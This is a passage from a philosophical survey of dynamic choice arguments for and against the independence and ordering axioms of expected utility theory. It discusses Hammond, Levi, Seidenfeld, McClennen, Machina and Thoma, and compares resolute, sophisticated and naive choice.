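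Ties cause difficulty for other sequential arguments too. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, defends several versions of independence. Under the weakest, an agent who prefers p to q must not prefer a mixture of q with r to the same mixture of p with r. Defending this version requires only minimal assumptions, and it already excludes the preferences in Rabinowicz's example. But it does not yield expected utility, even together with ordering and continuity. The versions strong enough to do that also exclude indifference between the two mixtures, and they require notably stronger assumptions.

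### From sure losses back to Seidenfeld

Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, examines Levi's theory alongside cumulative prospect theory, which relaxes independence. Steele criticizes Hammond's consequentialist argument and offers a related one modeled on a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets, chosen at different times, that together guarantee a loss. Steele thinks such an argument achieves Hammond's aims better. Levi can reject Hammond's axiom, but a sure loss is harder to dismiss because it is bad by the agent's own standards.

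Another of Rabinowicz's examples illustrates such a loss. The agent can pay the fee at the start to receive the gamble automatically if the 0.11 event occurs. If they don't pay and the event occurs, they will choose between the gamble and $1 million. The agent knows they would then take the million, and they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, so they pay. Yet if they declined to pay and later chose the gamble, they would get the same prizes in every case and keep the fee. A sophisticated agent can answer that this better plan was not feasible, because they would not have carried it out. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) also considers an argument from such costly commitments more promising than Hammond's original.

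Elga and Gustafsson extend the case against dropping independence to agents who dislike ambiguous evidence. Suppose an agent would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on the existence of extraterrestrial life, and rather bet against heads than against extraterrestrial life. The agent could learn whether the two propositions have the same truth value. If they do, the two bets in each pair pay the same. If they differ, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet against life, and a bet on life the same as a bet against heads. An agent with complete preferences must then weakly prefer either the bet on life to the bet on heads or the bet against life to the bet against heads. So at least one of the original preferences disappears whatever the agent learns. Elga and Gustafsson show that a sophisticated agent will pay to avoid choosing after learning the answer. Their proof does not use dynamic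 substitution.

The proof assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to Levi's agents. But Gustafsson argues separately, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, that incomplete preferences also expose an agent to a money pump. The student's lost grant is a loss of this general kind. However, the student may lose the grant for nothing but need not, since they can wait and then choose medicine, whereas the agent's only acceptable first move in Rabinowicz's example is to pay.

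Steele notes that some philosophers deny that sure losses matter. If they are right, Seidenfeld's argument becomes relevant again, because it distinguishes theories that relax independence from theories that relax ordering. Steele argues that the central issue in Seidenfeld's argument is how to model future choices between branches when the agent is indifferent between them, and that recognizing this makes the argument much more persuasive than its critics thought.

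Steele also considers how one might resist Seidenfeld's conclusion. If the conclusion depends on what happens at ties, one natural way is to say that agents follow their earlier plan when the later options are equally good. This is Rabinowicz's first way of treating a tie, and it blocks the proof of dynamic substitution. Rabinowicz thinks Seidenfeld would reject this assumption but, unlike resolute choice, it only requires agents to break ties in favour of the plan. Seidenfeld has therefore not shown that every agent who drops independence is incoherent. Levi's theory still has an advantage if losses that an agent could avoid are less serious than losses that their preferences make unavoidable.

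### Complete preferences or complete conduct?

Even if Hammond's argument succeeds, it may constrain only an agent's conduct, since it treats options that the agent cannot compare as ties. That constraint is enough to rule out the student's choices, because no transitive ranking can have A tied with B, B tied with A+, and A+ above A.

The student could satisfy Hammond's axioms without resolving the conflict between music and medicine. Suppose they give the two sets of values equal weight in every choice. A+ is then worth 6, while A and B are worth 5 each, so the student accepts early and keeps the grant. Other fixed weights might lead the student to medical school, but none would lead them to wait and then choose A. The student's choices fit a complete ordering, though the student may still consider the weights arbitrary.

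The student now has complete preferences if a preference is only a pattern in what someone would choose. But for Levi, preferences also express an agent's values, and the student's values still conflict. On his view, Hammond's theorem could at most give the student a reason to act on fixed weights, without showing that any particular weights are correct.

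## How did McClennen and later critics of independence judge Hammond's argument?

Levi, Seidenfeld and Hammond all assume that an agent who reaches a later choice point should choose as if the problem had begun there. McClennen rejects this assumption in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He derives ordering and independence from a set of plausible conditions, but argues that these conditions can conflict, and that the usual foundations of rational choice no longer hold once we weaken the conditions to remove the conflict.

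### Four conditions in place of one principle

Chapter 8 of the book, *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), is about Hammond, who appeals to a single principle, that acts are to be valued by their consequences. McClennen observes that the way Hammond explains and applies this principle commits him to a framework "closely related" to four separate conditions. Lotito formally defines these conditions, which concern plans and prospects, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A plan specifies a move for every choice point the agent might reach, and a prospect is the probability distribution over outcomes that a plan produces.

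Simple reduction applies to problems in which the agent chooses once, at the start, and chance determines everything afterwards. Under this condition, a plan is acceptable exactly when its prospect is acceptable among the available prospects. McClennen finds the condition in Hammond's remark that behaviour in a normal-form problem is acceptable if its consequences lie in the choice set.

Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence requires a plan to be acceptable in a tree exactly when it would be acceptable if the agent could choose the whole plan at the start. As evidence for this condition, McClennen cites Hammond's statement that the structure of the tree must be irrelevant to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. Together with simple reduction, the coincidence condition makes a plan's acceptability depend only on the prospects available, which is very nearly Hammond's consequentialist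 axiom.

Dynamic consistency links plans to later choices through two conditions, exclusion and inclusion. Exclusion rules out a plan at the start if the agent will later find its continuation unacceptable. Inclusion requires that, if the agent can still carry out a plan that was acceptable at the start, any continuation the agent then finds acceptable must also belong to such a plan. Hammond does not need to state dynamic consistency separately, because he builds a tree's choice set out of acceptable moves. An acceptable plan is therefore just a series of acceptable moves, and the agent has no other plan to depart from.

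Separability is Hammond's consistency in subtrees: the agent chooses at a later point as they would if the problem began there.

Hammond does not seem to mind having his argument divided up in this way, since he and Zank derive a similar list from consequentialism in *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*. From the four conditions McClennen proves independence and a "context-free" condition, which requires that the comparison of two gambles not depend on what else is on offer and provides much of what an ordering requires. But McClennen begins the next chapter, *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency*, by concluding that these theorems do not establish either result as a principle of rationality. Questions about which plans are feasible remain open, and McClennen also doubts that the conditions are connected to any intuitively secure notion of consequentialism. This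 doubt is close to Levi's complaint that weak consequentialism does not support Hammond's axiom.

### One tree, three ways of choosing

McClennen tests the conditions on an agent with the popular preferences, who likes $3,000 for sure better than a 0.8 chance of $4,000, but a 0.20 chance of $4,000 better than a 0.25 chance of $3,000. McClennen's own sums are $2,400 and $2,500, but the structure is the same. The tree includes a way out at the start:

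```
start --+-- wait --- chance --+-- 0.75 --> nothing
        |                     |
        |                     +-- 0.25 --> choose $3,000 or
        |                                  a 0.8 chance of $4,000
        |
        +-- leave -- chance --+-- 0.75 --> $1
                              |
                              +-- 0.25 --> $3,001
```

Leaving pays a dollar more than waiting and then taking the $3,000, however the chance event turns out. The extra dollar is too small to make leaving better than a 0.20 chance of $4,000. So at the start, the agent ranks waiting and then gambling first, leaving second, and waiting and then taking the $3,000 last.

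| Way of choosing | At the start | If the choice comes up | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Waits, planning to gamble | Takes the $3,000 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Leaves | Does not arise | Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence |
| Resolute | Waits, planning to gamble | Gambles | Separability |

The naive agent ends up with the prospect they ranked last. The sophisticated agent avoids this by foreseeing that they would take the $3,000 and ruling out the plan to wait and gamble, although they would have selected that plan if they could have chosen among whole plans. In McClennen's formal account, sophisticated agents still rank plans by their prospects, but they consider only plans whose every later move they would also make if the problem began at that point. The resolute agent gets the prospect they ranked first, but to do so they must gamble at a point where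 they would have taken the money if simply offered the same two options.

No agent with these preferences can satisfy all four conditions. Under simple reduction and coincidence, the agent plans to wait and gamble. Under simple reduction and separability, the agent takes the $3,000 at the later point, but dynamic consistency requires the later choice to match the plan. The remaining way to avoid the conflict is to reject reduction. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, notes that an agent may deny that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Few theorists have rejected reduction, perhaps because doing so makes probabilities in decision trees hard to work with.

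### The case for resolve

McClennen gives up separability because resolute agents do better by their own initial ranking and need not pay anyone to hold them to their plans. But an agent at the later choice point may ask why the initial ranking should still count. McClennen answers by appealing to cooperation within one person, and Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, quotes the description of resolute choice as a "cooperative arrangement" between an agent's present self and future selves. According to Etchart-Vincent, McClennen thinks such an arrangement is feasible if both the earlier and later selves can expect to benefit.

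By that test, the tree above is weak support for resolute choice. If the 0.25 event occurs, an agent who left at the start has $3,001, which the later self prefers to the gamble, so only the earlier self gains from the resolute plan.

The argument is stronger when the alternative to being resolute is a costly commitment, as in Rabinowicz's example of a sure loss. Suppose the agent cannot leave, but can pay $1 at the start for a device that takes the gamble automatically. A sophisticated agent buys the device. A resolute agent gambles without it and is $1 better off from both the earlier and the later point of view. The later self would do better still by taking the $3,000, but an earlier self who expected that would have bought the device.

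It is unclear whether people can be resolute in this way. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone offers you a lot of money if tonight you intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. You will receive the money before you have to drink, so by then you will have no reason to do it. If you can foresee this tonight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Jon Elster raised a related worry about states, like sleep, that people cannot reach by trying.

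Etchart-Vincent finds both objections too strong, and cites George Ainslie's account of private rules. Such a rule stays effective as long as the person never breaks it, so each temptation puts the whole rule at risk. This account is psychologically plausible, but it supports Hammond at least as much as McClennen. If taking the $3,000 would weaken the agent's resolve on future occasions, that damage is itself a consequence of taking it. An agent who gambles to avoid the damage is responding to future consequences, and so does not violate separability. Etchart-Vincent also reports that in the few experiments then available, people mostly conformed to separability and systematically violated dynamic consistency.

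Some economists model a sophisticated agent as a series of players, one at each choice point, who do not cooperate. Jaffray objects that players can bluff and betray one another, but one person's selves share a mind and cannot hide their intentions. Standard game theory cannot settle the matter either, because its players maximize expected utility and so already satisfy independence.

Jaffray proposes a limited form of resolve. An analyst lists the plans that no other plan dominates, then works back from the last choice points. At each one, the agent vetoes any plan whose continuation is worse than the best available by more than a fixed amount. At the start, the agent picks the best of the remaining plans. If the agent will give up $100 to keep a plan, they can wait and gamble only if the gamble is worth at least $2,900 to them when the choice comes up. A completely flexible agent follows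 the listed plan that looked best at the start, and an inflexible agent may have no plan left.

### Machina and the risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended similar behavior without requiring strength of will. Machina uses "consequentialism" to mean cutting off the rest of the decision tree and treating what remains as a new problem. This is McClennen's separability, and it differs from the axiom Hammond calls consequentialism.

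Machina argues that people who violate independence should not be required to ignore branches of a decision tree once chance has ruled them out. For them, the value of what happens on one branch depends on what could have happened on the others. Requiring them to ignore the other branches therefore imposes independence within the tree. They will predictably act inconsistently as a result, and this inconsistency gives them no separate reason to accept independence.

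Machina's agent instead evaluates the whole lottery, including risks already borne. An agent who waits and reaches the choice has survived a 0.75 chance of getting nothing. For Machina, that risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. The agent therefore still compares a 0.25 chance of $3,000 with a 0.20 chance of $4,000, and so gambles. Lotito regards this as substantially equivalent to resolute choice. Etchart-Vincent points out that Machina's agent, unlike a resolute chooser, still prefers the gamble when the time comes and so has no temptation to resist.

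Machina's best-known example is a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks for another toss. If the mother considered only what lay ahead, she would have to agree, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the gift, and she would have to agree again whenever the loser asked. Instead, she refuses because Benjamin has had his chance.

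The mother is surely right, but her case is a favourable one for Machina. Hammond can say that a gift awarded after a fair toss is a different consequence from a gift awarded without one. An agent who cares only about money can't give that explanation, and for such an agent an example that Howard Raiffa gave in 1968 counts against Machina. You draw a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins some prize, and a white one lets you choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa thought that once you have drawn a white ball, your choice should not depend on what the prize for orange would have been. On Machina's view it may, and two people with the same tastes and the same options may rightly choose differently because they have come through different lotteries. Machina has shown that people who violate independence can hold this view consistently,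 but anyone who shares Raiffa's intuition will still find it odd.

### Does an old plan have any force?

Hammond thinks that most critics of expected utility theory have not fully understood it, but counts Machina and McClennen among the few exceptions. His 1991 defence of consistency in subtrees contains a reply to resolute choice, though it does not mention the idea by name. Hammond says that if the norm's earlier recommendation differs from its present one, the earlier one "really carries no force". He makes an exception only for a resolution that still matters ethically, and he would count that resolution among the consequences.

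Suppose the resolute agent does care about keeping resolutions. Gambling as planned then has a consequence that gambling on an outright offer lacks, so the agent can treat the two differently and still comply with Hammond's axioms. Hammond's proof of independence fails because the choice inside the tree no longer matches the outright offer. The agent can keep the popular preferences over sums of money, and Hammond's theorem does not rule them out. McClennen could readily accept this result.

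However, McClennen's agent need not value resolutions for their own sake. They may care only about money and keep the plan because agents who keep such plans face better prospects. Hammond's exception does not apply to this agent, which leaves only his claim that the plan has no force. That claim restates separability, which McClennen rejects. But McClennen still has to explain what reason an agent has to gamble when they prefer $3,000 and can have it. The appeal to mutual benefit gives such a reason in the tree with the device, but not in the tree where the agent could have left with $3,001.

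### McClennen and Levi

McClennen's book came out a year before Levi's chapter, so it is not a reply to it, although in 1988 McClennen had thanked Levi for conversations that helped with a paper on dynamic choice. Levi keeps separability but rejects normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, because an agent cannot choose a complete plan at the start of a tree, whereas McClennen accepts coincidence and rejects separability. Levi also accepts independence, which each of an agent's utility functions satisfies, and objects to ordering. McClennen thinks Hammond has established neither axiom, but defended dropping independence in the exchange with Seidenfeld.

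Hammond's proofs of transitivity and independence each rely on both conditions, so rejecting either condition would in principle block either proof. Which one to reject depends on whether an agent can settle now what they will do later.

Etchart-Vincent illustrates this power with Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without being shipwrecked. He can have himself tied to the mast, or listen untied and then sail on. For Levi, the ropes matter because they add an option at the start that removes the dangerous ones later. Without them, Levi thinks, Ulysses can only predict what he will do. McClennen thinks a resolute enough Ulysses does not need the ropes. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* accordingly lists Levi's chapter among the works expressing doubt about whether choosing against one's preferences can be rational.

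The student torn between music and medicine may wait and then choose the conservatory, although no acceptable plan included that choice. This violates the inclusion half of dynamic consistency. Levi can answer that the student never had complete plans to choose from. Still, the student could be resolute with very little sacrifice. Having waited in order to study medicine, they need only pick it from two acceptable options, whereas a gambler has to turn down money they would rather have.

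### Which preferences are the ends?

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma proposes a reason why this dispute has been so hard to settle. Instrumental rationality means taking good means to one's ends, so whether an agent is irrational depends on which of their attitudes define those ends. Thoma argues that the case for separable preferences, which Hammond's independence axiom requires, shifts between two answers about which attitudes these are.

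On one answer, prospects matter in themselves. The agent's end might then be to get the best of the prospects still open, which supports taking the $3,000 when the choice comes up. Or it might be to do well by their preferences over all the prospects available at the start, which supports gambling. Hammond needs both separability and normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, but each of these ends supports only one of them. If the agent has both ends, Thoma thinks rationality requires some compromise between them but does not require the agent to change their preferences to remove the conflict.

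Thoma adds that if prospects are ends, we cannot defend even the mildest rules about risk. Someone with a strong enough desire for certainty might choose a guaranteed result over a gamble that turns out better in every possible case. If certainty is one of their ends, we cannot criticize that choice.

On the other answer, only outcomes matter, and prospects are just means to them. This gives us a way to criticize the sophisticated agent who loses $1 by buying the device. Seidenfeld replies that the better course was not available. Thoma answers that it was unavailable only because the agent insists on following their preferences over prospects, which nothing requires them to do if only outcomes matter.

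Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who wants only cookies and must decide whether to give up 40 of them for an even chance of 100. Either decision seems rational, because a desire for cookies does not determine how much risk to take in pursuing them. The same holds for the choice between $3,000 and a 0.8 chance of $4,000. So the agent may keep the dollar and later either gamble, as McClennen recommends, or take the $3,000. Both courses avoid the sure loss without requiring separable preferences.

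This is a strong objection to any argument that infers independence from the threat of a sure loss. Its weakest point is the claim that outcomes leave so much open. Thoma presents that claim as a presumption, which a defender of expected utility could try to overturn, and grants that separable preferences are one good way to avoid the loss.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, extends the diagnosis to the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive, and concludes that these standard requirements bind only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. Hammond's norm, which must give the same results in every tree with the same feasible set, describes such an agent well. If Thoma is right, instrumental rationality can require the student to rank music against medicine only if they want that kind of stability.
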